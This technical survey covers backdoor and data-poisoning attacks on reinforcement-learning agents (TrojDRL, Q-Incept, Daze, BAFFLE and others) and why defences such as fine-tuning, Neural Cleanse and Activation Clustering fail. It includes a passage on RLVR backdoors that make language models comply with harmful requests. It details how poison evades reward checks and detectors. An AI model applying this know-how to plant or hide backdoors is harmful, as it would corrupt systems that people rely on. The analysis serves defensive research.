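To check a labelled picture, a person asks whether the label fits. For a recorded step, the corresponding question is whether the action was right, and nothing in the record settles it. The reward scores only the immediate result. The right action in state $s$ is the one with the highest value of

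$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a') \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\big],$$

which is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards. A defender who knew $Q^*$ would not need the suspect policy, since always choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ is already the best possible policy.

A defender could try to estimate the right action for a few thousand states by brute force, but in Breakout this would take roughly three quarters as much play as a full training run. Suppose the defender puts a simulator into a given state, tries each of the game's four actions ten times, and lets the policy play on until it loses a life, which takes about 600 states. One label then takes 24,000 states of play, and a set of 2,500 labels, the usual size in the CIFAR-10 experiments, takes 60 million.

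The labels would also be poor. The length of play varies so much that an average of ten games has an error of more than 100 states. A single wrong step of the paddle usually does no harm, because the agent has time to correct it before the ball arrives. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found Breakout by far the easiest of seven environments to poison, and they suspect this tolerance for wrong steps is the reason. If standing still is usually harmless, a record of the paddle standing still looks normal whether or not an attacker wrote it.

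Missing labels also prevent defenders from removing the most suspicious training samples and retraining on the rest, a repair that works for classifiers. Kiourti and colleagues describe problems with both ways of retraining. Reinforcement learning sends the agent back into the environment, where it may meet new states, some of them poisoned. Supervised training needs correct actions as labels, but the suspect policy can supply only its own probability for each action.

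The reward is the easiest part of a record to check, because every environment has a highest and a lowest possible reward. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato point out that simply flagging any reward outside those limits catches TrojDRL in some games. In Q\*bert, for example, the natural rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of −1 is detectable. When they kept TrojDRL's rewards within the limits and poisoned 0.3% of the steps, its success rate was 22.5% in Q\*bert and 4.4% in Frogger.

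Their own attack, Q-Incept, obeys the limits and still reached 100% in both games. It changes the stored record afterwards so that steps that turned out well appear to have followed from the attacker's chosen action. The defender therefore cannot assume that the recorded action is the one the agent took. Each entry may look plausible by itself even though the connection between them is false. A defender with a trusted simulator could in principle replay a record and check whether the action leads to the recorded next state, but this requires the simulator's full state at that moment, which ordinary logs rarely contain.

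### When the environment belongs to the attacker

TrojDRL considers two attackers. A client who outsources training to the first receives a policy and usually no data, but can later run a copy of the game that the trainer does not control. The second, weaker attacker tampers with the environment in which the client trains. That client has every record, but any further samples would come from the same poisoned source, so the weak attacker is the harder one for a defender who wants a clean set. Some clients who outsource training have neither the data nor a way to collect clean samples, because they had no environment to train in.

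*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who writes the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. Their attack, Daze, sometimes shows the agent a trigger. If the agent does not respond with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator executes random actions for a few steps, so the agent does badly. The victim's own code computes every reward, so auditing the rewards would reveal nothing, as in the supply-chain attack. On four Atari games, the agents took the chosen action on 97.6% to 99.9% of triggered states, and without the trigger they scored about as well as clean agents or better. The backdoor also carried over to two physical robots, one of which accelerated into another robot at an intersection.

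Rathbun, Lin and colleagues conclude that defences which need clean data can't be used here, because the environment is adversarial. That is true if the tampered simulator is the only one available. The defender can get another copy of a standard game elsewhere, but a simulator made for one particular robot may have no substitute. Watching the simulator's behaviour may not help much in detecting tampering, since developers often deliberately add random disturbances to make robots more robust. Rathbun and colleagues' immediate advice is to use open-source or in-house simulators and read the code, although they add that this isn't infallible.

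If an attacker has tampered with the rollout buffer, as in the component-level attack of Vyas and colleagues, a defender who records rollouts through it will get poisoned data even from a clean environment. Vyas and colleagues' claim that the backdoor survives retraining follows from the attack's design, and they did not test it in a separate experiment. The claim also assumes that the defender reuses the same code. A defender who recorded and retrained with independently written software would escape the backdoor.

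### One poisoned state in 4,000

TrojDRL poisons one training state in 4,000 (0.025%). A person looking at one state per second without a break would need two and a half years to get through all 80 million, while Kiourti and colleagues' machine completed a training run about every 2.4 hours.

Checking a random sample is not much better. If a fraction $p$ of the states is poisoned, a sample of $n$ contains at least one poisoned state with probability

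$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For TrojDRL, a sample of 2,500 states has a 46% chance of including a poisoned one, and the defender needs about 12,000 states for a 95% chance. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reduced the share of poisoned states to 0.003% by poisoning only the states where the wrong action does the most damage. At that rate the defender would need about 100,000 states for the same 95% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the poisoned state in the sample.

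A random sample of 2,500 TrojDRL training states is entirely clean slightly more than half the time, and otherwise it usually contains only one or two poisoned states. An unchecked sample of this size may be good enough for a defence that needs only a rough picture of normal behaviour. Retraining needs far more data. Five per cent of TrojDRL's training states is four million, and about 1,000 of those would be poisoned, the same proportion as in the training that planted the backdoor.

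Not every attack gets by with so little poison, as the rates in these studies show.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Share of training data with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL, by Cui and colleagues | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions | 0.003% |
| TrojDRL, by Kiourti and colleagues | Observations and rewards, sometimes actions | 0.025% |
| Q-Incept, by Rathbun and colleagues | Stored records, with rewards inside the natural limits | 0.05% to 1%, and 7.5% to 10% in a driving task |
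| Daze, by Rathbun and colleagues | The simulator's behaviour, but no rewards | 0.3% to 1% |
| Supply-chain attack, by Liu and colleagues | Only an opponent's moves | 3% |

These shares come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but attackers under tighter restrictions generally used more poison. At 3%, a sample of 100 steps would almost certainly include a trigger. In the supply-chain attack, though, the trigger looks like a pause in play, so sampling it would not help a defender who did not already suspect pauses.

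### What a clean simulator can supply

These difficulties can seem overstated for an Atari agent, because the game emulator is public software that anyone can run. At the speed of Kiourti and colleagues' machine, it generates 50,000 states, the number of training pictures in CIFAR-10, in under six seconds. Nobody has to verify those states one at a time if no attacker could have put a trigger in them. Cui and colleagues assume that their attacker can run a simulator of the clean environment for an unlimited time, and a defender can often do the same. Several defences for agents rely on such a simulator.

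The objection is right if three conditions hold: the simulator comes from someone other than the suspected attacker or the defender has inspected its code, the software that records the play is sound, and the trigger does not occur in ordinary play. A client who receives a TrojDRL agent from an outsourced trainer and runs it in an independent copy of Breakout meets all three and can collect clean states with little effort. A client whose only simulator is a Daze simulator does not meet the first condition. If an agent plays against other agents, ordinary opponents may make the trigger moves by chance. A robot without a good simulator has to collect its states in real time, so they may be clean, but they accumulate slowly.

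Clean states can serve many of the purposes that clean images serve for a classifier. The defender can use them to find neurons that are idle in normal play and can place candidate patches on them, as Kiourti and colleagues did when they tried Neural Cleanse on their agents. The defender can also check repairs without labels by measuring the agent's return in the environment before and after the repair.

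Unlearning a reconstructed patch requires the correct answer for the input underneath it, which comes with a labelled image but not with a state. A defender who stamps the patch on a Breakout screen, for example, does not know which way the paddle should move. The defender could instead use the action that the suspect policy takes on the same screen without the patch. That action is probably sensible, since the attacker wants the policy to play well when there is no trigger, but it is only as good as the policy, and the defender needs to have found the patch first. When the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves, the defender cannot simply remove it from the screen, because those moves have already changed the state of the game.

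The other substitute is the reward, which the defender can use to correct the policy by continuing to train it in the clean environment. But the agent meets no trigger there, so it is never penalised for responding to one. Liu and colleagues trained a victim of their attack against normal players for another 128,000 steps. The triggers' success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and the triggers still reduced the victim's return from 9.4 to 3.1.

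### Verified answers in language-model training

In some reinforcement learning on language models, called training with verifiable rewards, each prompt (a maths problem, for example) has a known correct answer, and a rule-based program called a verifier rewards the model when its final answer matches. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in such models without changing the verifier, by adding 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples. Performance on ordinary tasks held up. Across five models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger present rose from 9–25% before training to 60–76% afterwards. The known answers did not prevent this, because the verifier checks only the final answer. A person reading the poisoned prompts would probably have noticed the harmful requests in them. An older attack, described in *Universal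 Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), poisons the ratings that people give a model's responses. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to corrupt the reward model, the network that learns to score responses as the raters would, but the backdoor survived the reinforcement learning that followed only at higher rates, which were probably impractical for an attacker. Guo and colleagues' attack avoids that obstacle because training with verifiable rewards uses no reward model.

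## Why logged trajectories are hard to verify

A developer who trains an agent from a log often has no environment to run, so they can't repeat a step to see whether the same action has the same result. Any clean data has to come from the log itself, from someone the developer trusts, or from new data collection. By contrast, a client who suspects that an agent has a TrojDRL backdoor can run a fresh copy of Breakout.

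### Where the records come from

Offline datasets often combine crowdsourced or third-party data, which makes their integrity very hard to ensure (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *CS-GBA*). Recommender systems, for example, train on user trajectories that several parties have logged (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *UBA-ORL*).

A developer who trains on a log often does not know the policy $\pi_\beta$ that collected it. If they did, they could compute $\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for every record and pick out those whose action the policy would almost never have taken. Without $\pi_\beta$, an odd action may be poison, a contributor's mistake or a deliberate experiment. Removing every odd action would also damage the dataset, because a learner needs to see different actions to find out which are better.

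Gong and colleagues recommend that the owner of a dataset publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anybody alters the contents. A developer can then easily check that a downloaded file is the one the owner released by recomputing the hash. The hash doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when the owner computed it. This could happen under both Gong and colleagues' threat model, where the attacker may be the data provider or maintainer, and Wang and colleagues', where the attacker is a legitimate contributor.

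### Judging a single record

A record from Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, consists of 17 positions and velocities, six joint torques and a reward. People can check a photograph's label by looking at the picture, but nobody can tell from these 24 numbers whether the torques suit the posture. Software can check that each number lies within its usual range, but an attacker can choose values within that range.

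Bad actions are harder to define when actions are continuous. In Breakout, a checker could compare the recorded button with the three others. Six torques can take infinitely many combinations, and many neighbouring ones work about equally well, so the checker would also have to decide how far an action can be from a good one before it counts as bad.

A defender can't reliably judge a logged action by its immediate reward either. Suppose a car brakes behind a stopped lorry and receives a reward of 0, then drives on for 100 steps at a reward of 1 each. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the moment of braking is about 63. Another car accelerates instead, receives a reward of 2 and crashes, which ends the episode with a return of 2. A filter that kept records with high rewards would keep the crash and discard the braking. Gong and colleagues, considering the problem from the attacker's side,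 rejected the idea of finding bad actions by scanning a log for low rewards. A reasonable policy usually collected the log, so even its lowest-reward actions may be sensible.

If the developer has the whole trajectory, they can add up the later rewards, which would catch the crash in this example. But the sum also depends on luck and on everything the agent did afterwards, so a good action followed by a blunder can get a low total.

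Many learning algorithms deal with this by training a network $Q$ to approximate $Q^*$, the return to expect from an action followed by perfect play. The network's target for each record is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a').$$

The network on the right is the one in training, or a recent copy of it, so a record's target changes during training and depends on what the network has learned from other records. Wang and colleagues note that an offline record therefore has no fixed label. This means the same record can be harmless or harmful depending on the rest of the file.

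The records are also not independent, because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. A thousand consecutive records from one run may therefore contain little more information about the collecting policy than a few dozen, and a checker who approves many of them has mostly approved the same behaviour repeatedly. The connection between records does allow one possible test, because each recorded action should lead from its recorded state to the next. The developer could fit a model of the environment's dynamics to the log and flag the steps it predicts badly. However, that model would learn from the poisoned file, and it would also predict badly in rare but legitimate situations.

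### BAFFLE

An attacker who edits a log to teach an agent to fail also needs to know which actions are bad, and the log doesn't mark them. Lowering the reward for good actions when the trigger is present would teach the agent to avoid those actions, but not which bad action to take instead. For their BAFFLE attack, Gong and colleagues found bad actions by training an agent on the same log to collect as little reward as possible. This works because the log already covers many situations. An agent that learned to fail by acting in the environment would fall over at the start of each episode and never learn how to ruin a run that was going well.

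Gong and colleagues then altered a random 10% of the records, which requires only the file itself. In each one, they added the trigger to the state, replaced the action with the failing agent's choice and set the reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the log.

Each altered record looks ordinary on its own. For the simulated robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset, which would pass a range check. For a driving task, it is a small white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image, which a person might notice if they looked at the right frame. The reward is high but not unusual. If the attacker changes a single record in the middle of a good run, adding up the later rewards makes the change harder to detect, because the good results of the original action now follow the planted one.

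All the altered robot records share the same three velocity readings and the same reward, so counting repeated values across the whole file should find them. The Half-Cheetah log contains 100,000 such records. Gong and colleagues did not test this check, and an attacker could probably defeat it by varying the values slightly. When the researchers added small random noise at test time, the trigger still worked almost as well, reducing return by an average of 30.4% instead of 31.0%.

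In their 2022 tests, Gong and colleagues used four logs from D4RL, a public benchmark collection for offline reinforcement learning. They trained agents on each poisoned log with nine algorithms, including several that stay close to the logged actions and one that simply imitates them. The table gives the average loss of return across the nine algorithms, after rescaling returns so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best clean agent scored 1. In the last column, the trigger appeared once and lasted 20 steps, which is 2% of a robot episode and about 10% of a driving episode.

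| Task | Observation | Action | Records in the log | Loss without trigger | Loss with 20-step trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 11 readings | 3 numbers | 2 million | 9.6% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah, a runner | 17 readings | 6 numbers | 1 million | 0.3% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D, a two-legged walker | 17 readings | 6 numbers | 1 million | 3.0% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane, a simulated car | 48 × 48 colour image | 2 numbers | 100,000 | 0.7% | 47.4% |

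Without the trigger, performance fell by an average of 3.4% across the four tasks. A developer would hardly notice that, since they have no clean agent to compare with. Higher poisoning rates tended to reduce ordinary performance further, which is why Gong and colleagues settled on 10%. When the same 20 triggered steps were spread evenly over a robot episode instead of coming in a row, performance fell by only 13% to 28%, presumably because the robot had time to recover.

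A control experiment supports the claim that the backdoor causes the loss. When the trigger appeared on every twentieth step, cleanly trained agents lost 3.3% of their return on average, and poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions and ignores the rewards, lost 59.9% on average with the 20-step trigger, more than several of the algorithms that learn from reward. The planted actions were therefore enough to install the backdoor, and a developer who corrected every false reward in the file would still have trained a backdoored agent with this algorithm.

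The size of the damage is less certain than these averages suggest. In the driving task, five of the nine poisoned agents had barely learned to drive, with returns below 50 even without the trigger, compared with 440 for the best clean agent. The 20-step trigger reduced the other four agents' returns by 34% on average, but by only 9% for one of them.

Zhao and colleagues also reran BAFFLE to compare it with their own attack. On the Half-Cheetah log, a 20-step trigger reduced the return of three algorithms by 2% to 3%, whereas Gong and colleagues had reported losses of 52% to 59% for the same three. On Walker2D, the losses were 2% to 36% in the rerun and 55% to 64% in the original study. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two studies agree much more closely when the trigger appears on every tenth step. For CQL, an algorithm that assigns lower values to actions missing from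 the log, the return on Half-Cheetah fell from about 4,700 to 3,048 in the original study and to 2,944 in the rerun. Poisoning a log can plant a working backdoor, but the large losses first reported for a single 20-step trigger need another independent test.

### Can a developer carve out a clean subset?

The simplest plan is to draw records at random and hope. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the chance that 50 randomly drawn records are all clean is

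$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

or about one in 200. On average five of the 50 are poisoned, and a draw of only seven records is already more likely than not to include one. TrojDRL's poisoning was so sparse that a sample of 2,500 states had an even chance of being clean. The same sample from a BAFFLE log would contain about 250 poisoned records. Drawing at random costs almost nothing, but the subset has the same share of poison as the file it came from.

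A randomly drawn trajectory is more likely to be clean if the attacker altered whole trajectories, as Wang and colleagues do, than if the attacker altered scattered records. If 10% of the trajectories are poisoned, one random trajectory has a 90% chance of being clean, and ten have a 35% chance of all being clean. If 10% of individual records are poisoned instead, a robot episode of 1,000 steps contains about 100 poisoned records, and practically no trajectory in the file is clean. The developer doesn't know which pattern the attacker used or whether a particular draw was clean. Certified training doesn't require this knowledge because it assumes only a limit on the share of poisoned data.

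Trusting one contributor is a better option if the file still records who supplied what. Suppose ten contributors supplied equal shares and one of them is the attacker. A developer who has good reason to trust one of the other nine can use that person's records as a clean set. In the Half-Cheetah log this would be 100,000 records, more than most image-classifier defences use. However, these records cover only the situations that the contributor's policy reached. A cautious driver's log may contain no near-collisions, and an agent repaired on it could lose its ability to handle them. The developer has to trust the contributor's equipment and software as well as their intentions, and many pooled datasets may not record who supplied each part.

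The remaining option is to collect new data under supervision. The effort required depends heavily on how long each step takes. A clean set equal to 5% of the Half-Cheetah log would contain 50,000 records. A robot that records 20 steps per second would produce them in about 42 minutes, plus the time for resets and repairs. A hospital that makes one treatment decision per patient per day would need 137 patients for a year to collect as many, and would have to justify every decision to them.

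The developer also has to choose a policy to collect the new data. The suspect agent already performs well, but the developer wants to avoid running it on real equipment until it has been cleared. A hand-written controller or a human operator is safer. Even if their records are free of triggers, they may show worse behaviour than the original log, so an agent retrained on them may get worse at its task.

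Even a perfectly clean subset might not be enough, since fine-tuning on clean records barely weakened the backdoors that Gong and colleagues had planted.

### Attacks since 2025

Later attacks have made it harder to find a clean subset. *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) implanted a backdoor in trained models that predict the next action from a recorded sequence, using about 0.3% of the trajectories. A developer who downloads such a model could check every record in the original log and find no tampering, because the attacker never changed the log.

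Dai and colleagues tried five defences, all against a single target action. The most successful, fine-tuning, used only ten trajectories, but they had to be clean. It cut the attack success rate on Half-Cheetah to near zero and kept the agent's ordinary performance, although the agent's actions under the trigger were still close to the attacker's target. Of the other four, projecting each state onto the directions most common in clean data stopped most attacks but left the agent unable to do its task, and pruning the neurons with the smallest weights didn't reduce attack success at all.

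In *CS-GBA*, Zhao and colleagues poisoned only the 5% of records that most influence learning. At that rate, 50 records drawn at random have an 8% chance of all being clean, compared with 0.5% when 10% of records are poisoned. But a developer who picks the most informative records for the clean set is more likely to choose poisoned ones, since those are the records the attacker altered. They tested the attack on three algorithms that restrict or penalise unfamiliar actions, but not on any backdoor defence. On Walker2D, CQL's return fell from 3,430 to 452 when the trigger appeared on every tenth step, but only to 3,166 when it appeared on every twentieth.

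*UBA-ORL* describes an attack that works through data deletion. A contributor submits some trajectories that plant a backdoor and others that counteract it, then makes a privacy request to have the second group deleted. Across two tasks and three algorithms, a ten-step trigger reduced the agents' return by 10.1% on average before the deletion. After the developer deleted the trajectories and retrained from scratch, the reduction was 23.4 percentage points larger. Deleting the same number of clean trajectories instead had a much smaller effect.

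The attack requires a provider who will delete one batch of a contributor's data and keep another. A provider who always removes everything from the same contributor would delete the backdoor along with the camouflage. Wang and colleagues say they offer no defence designed for this attack and suggest auditing the agent's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find it.

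## How image-classifier defences performed on backdoored agents

TrojDRL (2019), BACKDOORL (2021) and BAFFLE (2022) each backdoored agents and then tested image-classifier defences on them. Most of the backdoors survived. In two of the studies the defender had plenty of clean experience for fine-tuning, so a lack of clean data explains only part of the failure. The defences also failed because of what the attacker made the agent do, how the trigger was spread over time and how rarely it appeared in training.

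### Neural Cleanse on two Breakout agents

Kiourti and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on two Breakout agents and treated each of the game's four actions as a possible target. For the agent with a targeted backdoor, the search found a patch close to the real trigger, a 3-by-3 square in the top-left corner of the screen. For the agent with an untargeted backdoor, it found a different patch for each action and missed the real trigger.

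The search fails on the untargeted attack because it looks for a trigger that leads to a single action. In that attack, Kiourti and colleagues replaced the agent's action with a random one whenever the trigger appeared, and rewarded it, so the agent learned to spread its choices over many actions. Suppose it takes each of the four actions with probability 1/4 when it sees the trigger. The real trigger then has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per state for any candidate action. If a targeted backdoor works 99% of the time, its trigger has a loss of about 0.01 for the target action. Since the search minimises this loss, it moves away from the real untargeted trigger towards any patch that pushes the policy firmly to one action.

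Kiourti and colleagues judged the success with the targeted agent by eye, but a defender who didn't know the trigger would normally rely on the anomaly index, which works poorly with four actions. Suppose the search gives masks of size 9, 40, 60 and 80. The median is 50 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of $41 / 29.7 \approx 1.4$. That is below the usual cut-off of 2.0, so the defender would clear the agent even though one mask is less than a quarter the size of any other. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 give a steadier median than the handful of actions in many games.

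### Fine-tuning on clean play

Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on agents whose trigger was an opponent that stood still. They generated 1,000 normal episodes for each of four contests, trained the backdoored agent on them for 200 epochs, and then had it play 1,000 games. The table gives the share of games the agent won.

| Contest | No trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, after fine-tuning |
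|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid bodies | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid bodies | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo, humanoid bodies | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the lost wins in Sumo, somewhat more than half in the four-legged race and a fifth in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid race, it lowered the win rate from 9.9% to 5.0%. With 1,000 games for each figure, that drop is too large to be luck in the games, although another fine-tuning run might have turned out differently. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another 500 epochs of training changed the win rates by no more than about one point.

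Wang and colleagues attribute the limited effect of fine-tuning to the rarity of the trigger in normal play, which strengthens the winning behaviour but gives the agent little chance to unlearn the losing behaviour. Some of the gains may also come from better play in general rather than a weaker backdoor. Wang and colleagues report the fine-tuned agents' results only for games with the trigger, and a better player would also win more of those.

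Gong and colleagues gave fine-tuning better conditions in their BAFFLE study. They had poisoned each log by replacing 10% of its records, and they used the original records as the clean set. These were ideal because they came from the same source as the rest of the log and the poisoned agents had never seen them. For Half-Cheetah, the set contained 100,000 records, or 10% of the log, twice the 5% share common in image-classifier experiments. They fine-tuned each agent for a tenth of its original training time, then showed it the trigger on every twentieth step.

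| Task | Return lost to the trigger before fine-tuning | Rise in triggered return needed for full recovery | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 39.2% | about 64% | +3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 23.4% | about 31% | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 29.9% | about 43% | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane | 17.2% | about 21% | +1.2% |

Each figure is an average over nine learning algorithms, and the recovery column is a rough calculation from the losses. Even on Half-Cheetah, the best case, fine-tuning recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to the trigger.

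Liu and colleagues more recently got a similar result when they took an agent backdoored by their supply-chain attack and fine-tuned it against normal players. Most of the improvement came early. The trigger's success rate had fallen to 69.7% by step 102,400 of 128,000 and was almost the same at the end. They compare fine-tuning to training with fewer triggers, and their attack had also worked when triggers were rare.

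### Two defences that sort the training data

Activation Clustering (Bryant Chen et al., 2018) and Spectral Signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) need the poisoned training data and the model trained on them, but no clean set. Both start from the network's activations in its last hidden layer. These activations should differ between a picture the classifier labels "ship" because of a white square and one in which it has recognised a ship.

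Activation Clustering takes all the samples that the network assigns to one class and compresses their activations to a few numbers each. It then splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of two centres. If the class is poisoned, the smaller group should contain the poisoned samples. Spectral Signatures gives each sample a score instead. If $h_i$ is the activation vector of sample $i$, $\bar h$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most, the score is

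$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest. Neither method needs a clean set, but both assume that most of the data are clean and that poisoned samples stand out.

Poisoned samples stand out less when they are rare. If they make up a share $f$ of the group, and their average activation is a distance $D$ from that of the clean samples, this gap adds $f(1-f)D^2$ to the variance of the activations. Spectral Signatures works only if this added variance exceeds $\sigma^2$, the variance of the clean samples in the direction where they vary most. $D$ must therefore exceed about 3.3 standard deviations with 10% poison, and about 63 at TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%. A similar calculation for k-means, assuming the clean samples form a single bell-shaped cloud, gives thresholds of about 2.7 and 50.

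Kiourti and colleagues tried Activation Clustering on their targeted Breakout agent, but it failed to detect the backdoor. They blame the low poisoning rate. However, even in a test sample with 10% poisoned states, k-means placed those states inside one of two clean groups, because the agent had two separate reasons for choosing the target action in ordinary play. The poisoned states formed their own group when k-means was set to find three groups, but the researchers could tell this only because they knew which states they had poisoned.

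They did not run Spectral Signatures, partly because it is difficult to retrain an agent once the suspicious states are removed. Offline reinforcement learning mostly avoids this difficulty, since the developer can delete records from a log and retrain on the rest without going back to an environment.

The BAFFLE study, with 10% of the records poisoned, is therefore a fairer test of both methods. Gong and colleagues gave each agent a mix of poisoned and normal observations, compressed the activations for each observation to three numbers, and split the observations into two groups. They flagged a group as poisoned if it held less than 35% of the observations. For Spectral Signatures, they removed 1.2 times as many records as they had poisoned, but a real defender would not know how many records were poisoned.

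They report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and recall $R$ (the share of poisoned records that the method flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1. On a log where 10% of the records are poisoned, flagging 12% of the records at random would score about 0.11, and flagging every record would score 0.18.

| Task | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Average of the two |
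|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Walker2D | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Carla-Lane | about 0.42 | about 0.26 | 0.34 |

The Carla-Lane entries for the separate methods come from the nine agents' clustering scores and the published average. On Hopper and Half-Cheetah, both methods did about as well as guessing.

Activation Clustering worked much better on the best driving agents than its average for the task suggests. It scored 0 on three of the nine agents and close to 0.1 on two more, but four of those five had barely learned to drive. For the three agents with the highest ordinary returns, it flagged every poisoned record. Its precision was 100% for the agent trained with CQL, 89% for the one trained with IQL, a method that estimates values only from logged actions, and 52% for the one trained by behavioural cloning. A developer would choose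 one of these three agents to deploy, and could delete the flagged records and retrain, but Gong and colleagues did not test that step. They also don't report how often the 35% rule flags a group in a clean log, where k-means would still divide the records in two.

The trigger in the driving task was a white patch, and Gong and colleagues suggest that it was easier to detect because it differed so much from the surrounding pixels. The robot triggers were three ordinary velocity readings. A running robot's activations also probably differ a great deal between phases of its stride, so splitting them into two groups may separate those phases instead of separating poisoned records from clean ones. Because the actions are continuous, the defender has no classes to sort the records into before splitting them.

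### Why clean samples can leave a backdoor untouched

The failure of fine-tuning in BAFFLE needs another explanation, because the defender had clean data and a log with a high poisoning rate. A small example shows how a backdoor can escape. Take a policy that chooses between left, stay and right. Its input consists of ordinary features $x$ and one trigger feature $z$, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in every clean sample. Each action $a$ has a weight $v_a$ on the trigger feature, and its score and probability are

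$$h_a = w_a\cdot x + v_a z, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{h_a}}{\sum_b e^{h_b}} .$$

Fine-tuning on a clean sample with the correct action $a^*$ reduces the loss $-\log \pi(a^*\mid s)$. The gradient on the trigger weights is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_a}\big(-\log \pi(a^*\mid s)\big) = \big(\pi(a\mid s) - \mathbb{1}[a=a^*]\big)\, z .$$

Since $z = 0$ in every clean sample, this gradient is zero however many samples the defender has. Training from reward gives the same result because the update for an action contains the same factor $z$.

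Suppose that in some state the ordinary features give "left" a score of 3 and the other two actions 0, and that the trigger adds 8 to the score for "stay". The policy goes left 91% of the time without the trigger and stays 99% of the time with it. Fine-tuning then raises the score for "left" to 5. The policy now goes left 99% of the time without the trigger, which looks like an improvement, but it still stays 95% of the time with it. The drop from 99% to 95% comes from the change in the ordinary weights, since the trigger's weight is still 8.

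Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, does shrink the trigger weight, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, the weight is multiplied by $1 - 0.000005$ at each step. After 50,000 steps it falls from 8 to 6.2, and a policy whose ordinary scores are still 3, 0 and 0 would stay 96% of the time when the trigger is present. Halving the weight would take about 139,000 steps.

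An attacker can deliberately build a backdoor that fine-tuning may not remove. The weight-editing attack of Vyas and colleagues turns one neuron in the first layer into a switch that responds only to the pixels covered by the trigger. Its weights and bias are set so that its output is close to zero unless those pixels nearly match the trigger. On a clean screen where the output is exactly zero, a standard ReLU neuron receives no gradient, and neither do the weights that lead out of it. Fine-tuning on such screens would improve the rest of the policy but leave the switch unchanged. In 2025, Vyas and colleagues tested this attack against SHINE and BIRD, two reinforcement learning defences that retrain or fine-tune the policy. Both repaired agents backdoored with TrojDRL but not the agents with edited weights. Vyas and colleagues attribute the failures to the defences' focus on finding triggers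 in the input, though the lack of a gradient may also have contributed.

Fine-tuning can still work in a deep image classifier because the backdoor usually shares neurons with ordinary features. Let $h(x)$ be the last-layer activations for a clean picture $x$, let $d$ be the change in activations that the trigger causes, and let $u_a$ be the output weights for class $a$. The trigger then adds $u_a \cdot d$ to the score for that class. One step of fine-tuning on $x$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes that amount by

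$$-\eta\,(p_a - y_a)\; h(x)\cdot d,$$

where $p_a$ is the predicted probability of class $a$, and $y_a$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the three-action policy, $x$ and $z$ are separate inputs, so the product $h(x)\cdot d$ is zero. In a deep network it rarely is. Neurons that respond to the edges of a white square also respond to edges in ordinary photographs, so updates on clean pictures can disturb the effect of the trigger. Earlier layers change too, and no clean sample pushes the backdoor back into place unless it happens to resemble the trigger.

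By the same formula, fine-tuning can fail when the network is already confident on the clean samples, because $p_a - y_a$ is then close to zero and the step changes almost nothing. That may be why plain fine-tuning did so much worse on one of Xu and colleagues' two sets of patch-poisoned networks than on the other. Fine-tuning may fail on an agent for the same reason, or because the backdoor shares few neurons with the agent's ordinary behaviour. Gong and colleagues did not measure this overlap, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

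### Varying outputs and triggers spread over time

Gong and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on their 36 agents. It identified a trigger in one of the nine Walker2D agents, one of the nine driving agents, and none of the nine Hopper or nine Half-Cheetah agents. They attribute this to the backdoor being untargeted. In BAFFLE, the planted action is whatever a failing agent would do in that state, so the trigger produces different torques from one moment to the next. This is harder to detect than a fixed wrong action, but it causes harm just as reliably.

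Continuous actions make Neural Cleanse hard to apply even when the attacker has a single target. A robot with six torques has no list of labels to search. A defender could make one by allowing each torque three settings, which gives $3^6 = 729$ candidate actions, each needing its own search. That would take a lot of compute but is possible, and it might find a backdoor with a fixed target. It would still miss BAFFLE's, because no single candidate is the target in every state. Gong and colleagues used the default settings for Neural Cleanse, and in their description of the test they don't explain what replaced the class labels.

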